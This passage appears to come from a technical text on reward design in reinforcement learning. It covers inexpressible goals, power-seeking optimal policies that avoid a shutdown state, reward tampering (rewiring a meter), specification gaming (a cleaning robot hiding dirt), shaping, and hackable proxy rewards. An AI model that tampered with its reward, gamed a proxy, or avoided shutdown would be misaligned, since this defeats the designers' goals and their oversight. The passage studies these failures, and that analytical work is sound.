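$$u(tA) + u(B) = u(tB) + u(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(tA) - u(A) = u(tB) - u(B).$$

Adding a step $t$ to the start of a history changes its utility by the same amount, $r(t)$, whatever follows. If the empty history has utility 0, the utility of any history is the sum of $r$ over its steps, which is the total reward of a finite-horizon MDP. More generally, $u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for a history $h$, where the discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step.

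The theorem supports two of the six assumptions. If a designer's goals satisfy the axioms, the reward can be a single number and can depend only on the current step of the process. It does not follow that anybody knows this reward, that the designer wrote it down correctly, or that the agent cannot interfere with it.

People's choices often violate the axioms, as Kahneman and Tversky showed. In response, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes expressing a goal from people's behaviour in pursuing it. The violations therefore don't refute the theorem, which concerns only goals that someone can state consistently. This distinction is less help to a designer who has to infer $r$ from people's choices, because those choices are the available evidence about the goal.

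### Goals that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues studied whether Markov rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. The rankings may be partial, leaving some pairs uncompared. For each kind, they proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express.

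One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, with any of the four directions acceptable. A smaller version shows why this is impossible. Suppose a courier works for two days, and a customer will accept morning deliveries on both days or afternoon deliveries on both days, but not one of each. Write $V(MA)$ for the total reward from delivering in the morning and then in the afternoon. For any rewards,

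$$V(MM) + V(AA) = r_1(M) + r_2(M) + r_1(A) + r_2(A) = V(MA) + V(AM).$$

If both acceptable plans were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The customer could pay 1 for each morning delivery and nothing for afternoons, which would make two mornings, an acceptable plan, optimal. But two afternoons, which are just as acceptable, would earn 0, while the unacceptable mixed plans would earn 1. If the courier cannot come on the first morning, the optimal plan is then an afternoon followed by a morning.

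This task violates the fifth axiom because the value of a morning on the second day depends on what happened on the first. Recording the first day's choice in the state solves the problem, as it did for other history-dependent rewards.

Abel and colleagues also describe a failure that needs no such repair, in which a task requires a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can make a policy that includes that action score higher than one that doesn't, since both produce the same histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such tasks by assuming that a designer judges policies only by the histories they produce.

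Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. This shows that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples, but a random set of policies is a poor model of what a designer would ask for.

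Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that checks whether a reward function can express a particular task. A policy's value is a sum of occupancies times rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm solves these inequalities with linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

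They also prove that a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both. Alice therefore needs to know Bob's environment before she can choose his reward. This is a problem for any analysis that treats a reward as a self-contained description of a goal and reuses it in a new environment.

Independence excludes other goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the example of constrained problems, where an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a courier should make as many deliveries as possible with no more than one parking fine a day on average. Plan A gives one delivery and one fine, plan B gives ten deliveries and two fines, and plan C is to stay at home. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C gives five deliveries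 and one fine on average, which is within the limit, while a toss between A and C gives only half a delivery. Mixing each plan with C therefore reverses the preference between A and B, which independence rules out.

The earlier agent that subtracted the variance from its expected total also violates independence. It prefers a certain 10 to a certain 6, but a certain 6 to an even chance of 10 or 6. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) go further and write that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. They cite the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom.

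That is too broad. The risk-sensitive score from the earlier section, $-\tfrac1\theta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$, ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected value of $u = 1 - e^{-\theta R}$. If the first step earns $x$ and the rest of the episode earns $R'$, then

$$1 - e^{-\theta(x+R')} = \big(1 - e^{-\theta x}\big) + e^{-\theta x}\big(1 - e^{-\theta R'}\big).$$

This has the form $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with a reward of $1 - e^{-\theta x}$ and a discount factor of $e^{-\theta x}$. If no step has negative earnings, the discount factor is at most 1 and all five axioms hold. An agent can therefore dislike risk and still maximize an expected sum of rewards, though those rewards differ from its earnings.

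The objection in *Three Dogmas* to completeness is harder to answer. *Three Dogmas* follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in arguing that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. A walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common unit either. A reward function assigns a number to everything, so it cannot leave such a pair unranked.

Giving two options the same reward expresses indifference between them, which is different from being unable to compare them. If a judge were indifferent between two sentences, making one a day shorter would lead the judge to prefer it. A day would probably make no difference to a judge who could not compare them because one is more merciful and the other more just. A reward function can represent only the first judge's attitude. Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what a scalar reward rules out and staying open to other ways of stating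 goals, such as constraints or logical formulas, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

### Results that hold for most rewards

If nobody knows what reward a future agent will have, one can ask what optimal policies have in common across many rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) takes this approach. Omohundro, Bostrom, Russell and others had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues set out to test the suggestion mathematically, using optimal policies as their model of highly intelligent agents.

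They start with an MDP without a reward function and consider a probability distribution over the rewards it might have. Rewards depend only on the state, and the process never ends. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average optimal value over that distribution:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\, V^*_R(s) - R(s) \,\big].$$

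The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control which state it starts in. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose an agent in a hallway can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right, into a room with three doors. Each door leads to a different state, where the agent stays forever. The reward of every state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The power of the off state is 1/2, the average of one such number, because the agent has no choice there. The power of the room is 3/4, the average of the largest of three, because the agent can pick the best door.

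If the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers to the four final states, and in 18 of them the largest number is behind one of the doors. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of these reward functions. This happens because more final states are available on the right, not because the agent has an instinct for survival.

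Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments with certain symmetries, such as when the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. They state that many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent have such symmetries. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open and, if the agent maximizes average reward, to move toward larger sets of possible final states.

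The tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. With a discount factor of 0, the agent in the hallway maximizes only the next state's reward, and with independent, identically distributed rewards it is as likely to prefer the off state as the room.

Claims about "most reward functions" are based on counting reward functions, but designers do not choose rewards at random. If the reward is certain to be 1 in the off state and 0 elsewhere, going left is optimal, and the off state has the most power under that distribution. Turner and colleagues point this out. If we know an agent's reward, we can learn from the count only what would happen if we rearranged the same reward values among the states. The count is more informative about an agent whose reward we don't know, provided we have no reason to think that its designers favoured the off state.

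The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the agent can choose between five ways of being switched off, and the modeller counts each as a separate state, then only three of the eight final states are behind the doors, and going right is optimal for 3/8 of the arrangements. A plausible reply is that a running agent can bring about far more distinct outcomes than a switched-off one. This reply depends on what the world is like and on which differences a reward might track, and the theorem relies on the model for both.

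Turner and colleagues do not say when power-seeking by large AI systems might become plausible, and they leave it to later work to extend their results from optimal policies to learned ones. Whether trained systems maximize reward at all is a separate question.

### Agents that can change the signal

All the analyses above assume that the agent cannot alter its reward. Suppose instead that the machine's controller receives its reward from a meter that it can rewire. Rewiring takes a day, earns nothing and leaves the machine's condition unchanged. From the next day on, the meter reads 10 a day, whatever the controller does.

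A controller that maximizes the readings gets $0 + 10 + 10 = 20$ by rewiring the meter on Wednesday. If it runs a Good machine on Wednesday and rewires on Thursday, it gets $4 + 0 + 10 = 14$, and the alternatives starting from Worn are worth even less. The controller therefore rewires the meter immediately, and after that, maintaining the machine does not increase its total.

If the agent instead evaluates the predicted consequences by the owner's actual earnings, rewiring the meter while the machine is Good is worth $0 + 6.5 = 6.5$ on Wednesday. That is less than the 8.75 from running the machine, so the agent leaves the meter alone. The Bellman equation and the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but the reward is the meter reading in the first case and the earnings the meter is supposed to measure in the second.

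Training data may not show whether the reward is what the machine earns or what the meter reads, because both hypotheses predict the same numbers as long as the meter works. Their predictions differ only after somebody tampers with the meter, and a learner that defines success by the readings would then count the 10 as a success.

Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and count it as another form of reward corruption. Their model is an MDP with a corruption function, which maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. The agent influences its observed reward by choosing which states to visit. They measure its performance by regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the actual world. They take the worst case over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

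If any corruption is possible, the mirror-world argument from earlier shows that no policy can reduce the worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. At most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and remain in any of them, and high true rewards are common. Even so, for any $q$ above 1 they construct a class of worlds with $n$ possibly corrupt states in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has a long-run regret of

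$$1 - \frac1n$$

per step, when the most it could lose is 1. With 100 such states, it can lose 0.99 at every step. The agent settles in the state that looks best, and in one of the possible worlds that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward does no better in this setting, because it has no way to tell which states are corrupt.

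Both agents fail because they can learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they have no other evidence against which to check a false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn about a state from other states. For example, a household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really so valuable. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, five reports are enough, since at most two can be wrong and the three correct ones agree.

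For agents without such information, Everitt and colleagues examine quantilization, a method proposed by Taylor. Rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$. If there are $S$ states and high rewards are common enough, at least $(1-\delta)S$ states pass the threshold. At most $q$ of them are corrupt and could be worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

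$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)S}\right).$$

A higher threshold means better states but fewer of them, so corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/S}$, which limits the regret per step to

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/S}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. If one in ten is corrupt, it is about 0.53.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. If one action leads to an honest state and hundreds lead to a corrupt one, an agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupt state. A quantilizing agent chooses among states rather than actions, so it picks the honest state half the time.

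These bounds assume that the corrupt states are in the worst possible places. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is not too pessimistic, because in their examples the corrupt states were exactly the ones the agent preferred, which would be very unlikely if corruption were scattered at random.

The assumption that an agent can remain in any state it likes is harder to defend, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it typically fails outside toy problems. They give a version of quantilization that doesn't need the assumption, but call that version impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

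Tampering also undermines the assumption that few states are corrupt. With the rewired meter, the state has to include whether the meter is intact. This gives four states (Good or Worn, each with an intact or rewired meter), and half of them are corrupt. At that proportion, even if all other assumptions held, the formula would allow a regret of 0.91 out of a possible 1.

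## Which errors in the reward change the optimal policy

A specified reward can be wrong in every entry and still lead to the right behaviour. If the owner of the machine records his earnings in cents instead of dollars, every number is 100 times too large, but the best action on each day stays the same. However, a mistake in a single entry can stop an optimal agent from ever repairing the machine.

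### Changes that keep policies in order

Multiplying the reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies the value of every policy by $c$, so the policies keep their order. If every episode lasts $H$ steps, adding a constant $b$ to every reward adds $Hb$ to every policy's value, which doesn't change the order either.

A constant bonus can change the optimal policy if the agent can end the episode early. Suppose a dealer offers 3.5 for the Worn machine on Thursday morning. Keeping it is worth 3, so the owner should sell. With a bonus of 1 for each day the owner acts, selling brings $3.5 + 1 = 4.5$ and keeping brings $3 + 2 = 5$, so an agent that maximizes the new reward keeps the machine. A constant penalty can instead make an agent quit a task that is worth finishing.

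Designers also add rewards that vary from state to state. If the only reward is at a distant goal, a learner may take very long to find it by chance, so the designer pays for progress along the way. This practice is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes the optimal policy. In the finite-horizon version, the designer assigns a number $\psi_h(s)$, called a potential, to every state at every step, sets $\psi_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

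$$\hat r_h(s,a,s') = r_h(s,a) + \psi_{h+1}(s') - \psi_h(s).$$

This reward depends on the next state $s'$, but averaging over $s'$ turns it back into a function of $s$ and $a$. To see why the change is harmless, add up the extra payments over an episode. Every potential from step 2 to step $H$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[\psi_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \psi_h(s_h)\big] = \psi_{H+1}(s_{H+1}) - \psi_1(s_1) = -\psi_1(s_1).$$

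The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. Summing from step $h$ onward gives $\hat Q^*_h(s,a) = Q^*_h(s,a) - \psi_h(s)$, so the differences in $Q$-value between actions at the same state and step don't change either.

Subtracting $\psi_h(s)$ is essential. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step towards its goal and 0 for every step away. It can then collect reward forever by stepping back and forth. With a potential that rises by 1 per step towards the goal, each step away gives a reward of -1, so a round trip adds up to 0. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. For a process that never ends, with discount factor $\gamma$, the added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged is $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$.

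The most helpful potential is the optimal value. If $\psi_h = V^*_h$, the shaped reward for taking $a$ in $s$ averages $Q^*_h(s,a) - V^*_h(s)$. This average is zero for the best action and minus the loss for any other, so a myopic agent would act optimally. On Thursday, for example, repairing a Worn machine would earn 0 and running it would earn −1. A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need shaping, but using even a rough guess as the potential puts some information about later consequences into the present reward.

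A constant bonus $b$ is also a case of shaping, with $\psi_h(s) = -b(H+1-h)$. This shows how to keep the bonus from changing the decision to sell the machine. The potential has to be zero once the episode is over, so an agent that stops early should receive all the remaining bonuses at once. Selling on Thursday would then bring $3.5 + 2 = 5.5$, again more than the 5 from keeping the machine.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from positive scaling and shaping, any change to the reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless we know more about the MDP. When we do know the transitions, other changes turn out to be safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all of them for discounted problems without a last step. The finite-horizon version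 follows from backward induction. Choose any numbers $W_h(s)$ with $W_{H+1} = 0$, and any losses $\ell_h(s,a)$ that are zero for the optimal actions and positive for all others. Then

$$\hat r_h(s,a) = W_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{h+1}(s') - \ell_h(s,a)$$

has the same optimal actions as $r$ at every step and state, and $W$ is its optimal value. Every reward function with those optimal actions has this form, since we can take $W = \hat V^*$ and $\ell = \hat V^* - \hat Q^*$.

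Unlike shaping, such a change can reorder the suboptimal policies. It could shrink the loss from running a Worn machine on Thursday from 1 to 0.01. An exact planner would still repair the machine, but a learner with slightly inaccurate value estimates might not.

### A potential left over at the end

The condition $\psi_{H+1} = 0$ is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer of the three-day controller gives Good a potential of 5 and Worn a potential of 0 at every step, including Saturday morning. On Friday, repairing a Worn machine earns a shaped reward of $-1 + 5 = 4$, and running it earns 1. The agent therefore repairs a machine that nobody will use again, and the owner gets 2 less than if the agent had run it.

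The error arises because the last potential in the sum above no longer cancels, so it works like the earlier refund for returning the machine Good. The agent's behaviour on Wednesday and Thursday stays the same. If the machine is Worn on Wednesday, it is Worn on Friday half the time, so the owner loses 1 on average and earns 4.5 instead of 5.5.

In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a simulated robot trains in 40-step episodes with a shaping potential that depends on its distance from its next target. Osei cites the 1999 theorem as a guarantee that this shaping cannot change the optimal policy. If the task really ends at step 40, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero from then on, but the distance is zero only when the robot has reached its target. Any distortion is probably small, because the discount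 factor is 0.95 and a reward 40 steps away is therefore weighted at only about 13%.

### How much a small error can cost

Suppose now that the specified reward is never far from the intended one, so that $|\hat r_h(s,a) - r_h(s,a)| \le \varepsilon$ at every step, state and action. Over an episode, the errors add up to at most $H\varepsilon$, so the two values of any policy differ by at most $H\varepsilon$. Let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ optimal for $r$. Then

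$$V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \;\ge\; \hat V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V_1^{\pi^*}(\rho) - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; V_1^{\pi^*}(\rho) - 2H\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher value than $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$.

This bound resembles the bound $2H\delta$ for errors in the action values, but here $\varepsilon$ is the error in one step's reward. These errors accumulate, so applying the earlier argument step by step would only bound the regret by $H(H+1)\varepsilon$, while comparing whole policies gives the tighter bound.

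No smaller bound holds in general, as the two-action task used for $2H\delta$ also shows here. Suppose the actions earn $2\varepsilon$ and $0$, but $\hat r$ gives both $\varepsilon$. Always taking the worse action is then optimal for $\hat r$ and loses $2H\varepsilon$. We can break the tie by lowering both the true and the specified reward of the better action by a tiny amount. The worse action is then the only optimal choice under $\hat r$, and the regret is still as close to $2H\varepsilon$ as we like.

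The regret can be zero even when $\varepsilon$ is large, for example if $\hat r$ is too high by 100 everywhere. We can therefore remove errors that don't affect the optimal policies before applying the bound. For instance, if the errors at step $h$ all lie in an interval of width $w_h$, subtracting the interval's midpoint from $\hat r_h$ leaves its optimal policies unchanged and reduces the largest error at that step to at most $w_h/2$. The regret is then at most $w_1 + \dots + w_H$.

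Occupancy measures give a sharper result. The value of $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$ is at least that of $\pi^*$, and writing both values as sums of occupancy times reward leads to

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} \big(d_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a) - d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)\big(\hat r_h(s,a) - r_h(s,a)\big).$$

The policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the estimated reward $\hat r$, and $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward. An error in $\hat r$ does harm only if the two policies visit the affected state-action pairs with different frequency. It is most dangerous when $\hat r$ is too high for something that $\hat\pi$ does often and $\pi^*$ does rarely.

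### A meter that counts defective output

A Worn machine produces many defective parts that nobody will buy, so running it earns only 1. Suppose the specified reward $\hat r$ comes from a meter that also counts most of the defective parts, so that the reward for running a Worn machine is 3. The rewards for running a Good machine and for repairing are still 4 and −1, so only one entry is wrong. Backward induction with $\hat r$ gives the following action values.

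| Step | Good: run | Good: repair | Worn: run | Worn: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Friday) | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 (Thursday) | 7.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 (Wednesday) | 10.75 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 |

Under $\hat r$, running is best everywhere, so the optimal policy never repairs the machine. Its total under $\hat r$ is 9 from Worn and 10.75 from Good. Under the true reward, the owner earns the same as the myopic owner did, which is 3 instead of 5.5 from Worn and 8.25 instead of 8.75 from Good.

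The bounds are loose here. The error is 2, so the simplest bound on the regret is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 12$. Even the worst policy, repairing every day from Worn, has a regret of only 8.5, earning −3. Removing the midpoint lowers the bound to 6. The agent runs a Worn machine on all three days, while the best policy does so only on Friday, with probability 0.5. The occupancy bound is therefore $(3 - 0.5) \cdot 2 = 5$, still twice the true regret of 2.5.

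The regret also doesn't grow smoothly with the error. Let $x$ be the specified reward for running a Worn machine, where the correct reward is 1.

| Specified reward $x$ | Days on which the agent repairs a Worn machine | Owner's earnings from Worn | Owner's earnings from Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1.5 | Wednesday and Thursday | 5.5 | 8.75 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Wednesday | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| above 2 | never | 3 | 8.25 |

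On Thursday, running a Worn machine for the rest of the week earns $2x$ and repairing it earns 3, so the threshold for $x$ is 1.5. An overestimate of less than 0.5 does no harm. If the machine starts Worn, even an overestimate of 0.9 loses the owner nothing, because an agent that repairs on Wednesday can't have a Worn machine on Thursday. With an overestimate of 1.1, the agent stops repairing and the owner loses 2.5. A designer who tests small errors and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that somewhat larger ones will have a small effect.

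The mistake is also hard to notice from the rewards. The meter is correct for a Good machine, so checking it when the machine is new won't reveal the error. It also gives rewards in the right order, with running a Good machine first, running a Worn one second and repairing last. But the optimal policy also depends on the sizes of the differences, because the agent is choosing between two days of poor output and a repair followed by a day of good output.

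Osei's cleaning robot has a similar sensor, which counts the cells of a five-by-five grid that don't look dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. In a test on 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing to the bin. One that carried the dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four pieces. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's score with shaping, the robot hid two pieces of dirt, delivered none and finished with a score of 23.

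Osei then penalized hiding dirt and ending an episode with undelivered dirt. The retrained robot hid nothing, delivered two pieces, and got the same sensor score as before. In this environment, the rise in the score always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalized events, so the penalty measures the sensor's error exactly. But a designer who could write this penalty would already know what the sensor was missing. The retrained robot also had 300 more episodes of training, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Both results come from one layout.

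### How experts write faulty rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning each had an hour to write a reward function for a simple task and choose a learning algorithm and its settings. They came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students. Each received $40, plus $10 if their trained agent was among the ten best.

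The task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants used the reward to guide learning as well as to express the goal.

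Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward function and compared its performance with that of the optimal policy for the exact reward. 83% of the reward functions passed this comparison when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Participants had to solve the task for any placement, so the other 53% failed to express it. They computed the policies with each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from that choice rather than from the four reward values.

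The experimenters asked participants to think aloud, which revealed a common cause. In 83% of sessions, the participant judged how good each situation was and gave better situations higher numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though each number is plausible on its own. Staying there earns 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that goes to eat will eventually get thirsty and receive −1 on each step of the walk back.

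One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But one of the same participant's reward functions gives 0.5 for that situation, and when food and water are far apart, the agent stays hungry under the optimal policy.

A reward designed by trial and error can work with one learner and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They retrained standard algorithms on every reward function that each participant had tried. Twenty-two participants had tried several and submitted one that worked for at least the easy layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier attempt did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In a separate experiment, the rankings of 5,196 reward functions under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated.

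Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 other practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The results are therefore relevant beyond the grid, though they come from one task with a known measure of success. Without such a measure, a designer can't run the comparison that exposed these errors.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

So far we have asked about the policy that is optimal for $\hat r$. A learning algorithm may never reach that policy, and on the way it moves through many others. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore ask whether any improvement under the proxy could make things worse under the intended reward. They call the pair $r$ and $\hat r$ hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

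$$\hat V_1^{\pi'}(\rho) > \hat V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \quad\text{and}\quad V_1^{\pi'}(\rho) < V_1^{\pi}(\rho).$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if no policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Ties don't count as reversals, so the pair can still be unhackable when two policies have equal expected return under the proxy but one is better under the true reward.

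Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The intended reward is 1 for each room. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never ranks a set of rooms above one that is worth more, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much.

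Ignoring differences in size can cause the same problem. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room. That is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5. Leaving out details is safe only if the missing details together matter no more than any detail that the proxy includes.

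Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot's policy is deterministic. Suppose the proxy omits the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic with probability ½, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores ½ under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the intended reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

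Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they put all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second case, that of a constant reward.

The proof relies on value being linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose that $r$ and $\hat r$ are unhackable and that neither is trivial. Some policy must then be best under both, since otherwise a best policy for $r$ and a best policy for $\hat r$ would form a reversed pair. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that selects one of these two at random at the start of the episode and follows it throughout, selecting the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of $\pi_\lambda$ under each reward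 rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum.

Any policy $\pi$ has the same value as some $\pi_\alpha$ under $r$ and some $\pi_\beta$ under $\hat r$. If $\alpha$ were smaller than $\beta$, the mixture $\pi_{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$ would be better than $\pi$ under $r$ and worse under $\hat r$, which would be a reversal. The same argument rules out $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both rewards put all policies in the same order.

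In a finite-horizon problem, the policy doesn't need to depend on the coin toss. The occupancy measure of $\pi_\lambda$ is an average of two occupancy measures, and some policy that depends only on the step and state has that average as its occupancy measure. Skalse and colleagues need a more technical argument for policies that must act the same way in a given state at every step.

The proof also shows that $\hat V^\pi$ equals $V^\pi$ times a positive number plus a constant. After scaling, the difference between the two rewards therefore has the same total under every policy. This requires the difference to be a shaping reward with zero potential at the end, in every state the agent can reach. Apart from trivial rewards, the only unhackable proxies for a finite-horizon task are thus the harmless ones from the start of this section.

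The theorem still holds even if we consider only policies within any fixed positive distance of the proxy's optimum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, where every intended reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that doesn't give exactly the same order. We can find such a proxy by gradually changing the intended reward until two policies are about to swap places. At that point their values are equal, and the proxy is unhackable because a tie doesn't count as a reversal.

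Skalse and colleagues see a tension between giving an agent a narrow task and caring about many other things. The reward for the task is then a proxy for the designer's broader values, and the pair is hackable unless both order all policies identically. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking that policy before deployment.

### Whether hackability means harm

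Almost every proxy is hackable, so we learn little from finding that a particular one is. Suppose the meter gives 1.2 for running a Worn machine instead of 1. The optimal policy is still correct, but the pair is hackable. Starting from Worn, always running the machine earns 3 for the owner and 3.6 on the meter. A policy that acts optimally three quarters of the time and otherwise repairs the machine every day earns 3.375 for the owner but only 3.45 on the meter. The meter ranks these two policies in the wrong order, but nobody would train an agent to follow the second.

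Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Because it treats both rewards alike, it also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be excellent for the designer, even when training on the proxy is very unlikely to find that behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size or weighting them by how likely training is to produce them. How training moves through policies as it optimizes a proxy is a separate question.

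*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also objects that, even if we know which policy the agent will follow, we can't tell from hackability or regret whether that policy is better or worse than having no agent. The agent with the faulty meter earns 3 from Worn and has a regret of 2.5. It is worth having if the machine would otherwise stand idle and earn nothing, but it leaves the owner worse off if he would otherwise run the machine himself and earn 5.5.

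The paper therefore measures performance against two other values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it is independent of the intended reward and follows the probability distribution with the shortest description in some programming language. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

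$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

With $\eta = 0$, this only means that the outcome is no better than if the agent were absent. With $\eta = 1$, the world has lost everything that made it suit the designer better than an arbitrary world. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In a worked example on a grid, where people have already moved the state close to what they want, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit.

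The worst possible value would be a poor reference point because it describes an agent that sets out to do harm. The paper gives an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a designer wants a beautiful city and fears spiders. The worst world for this designer is full of giant spider-shaped buildings. A random arrangement of blocks contains neither the city nor the spiders, so it represents losing everything built so far, without any malice.

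The definition makes sense only if the baseline is above the orthogonal value, which the paper shows in examples but does not prove in general. The argument that simple distributions are disastrous is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language. Performance is also averaged over the designer's uncertainty, so it can be high when success is likely, even if there is a small chance of disaster.

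### Leaving something out

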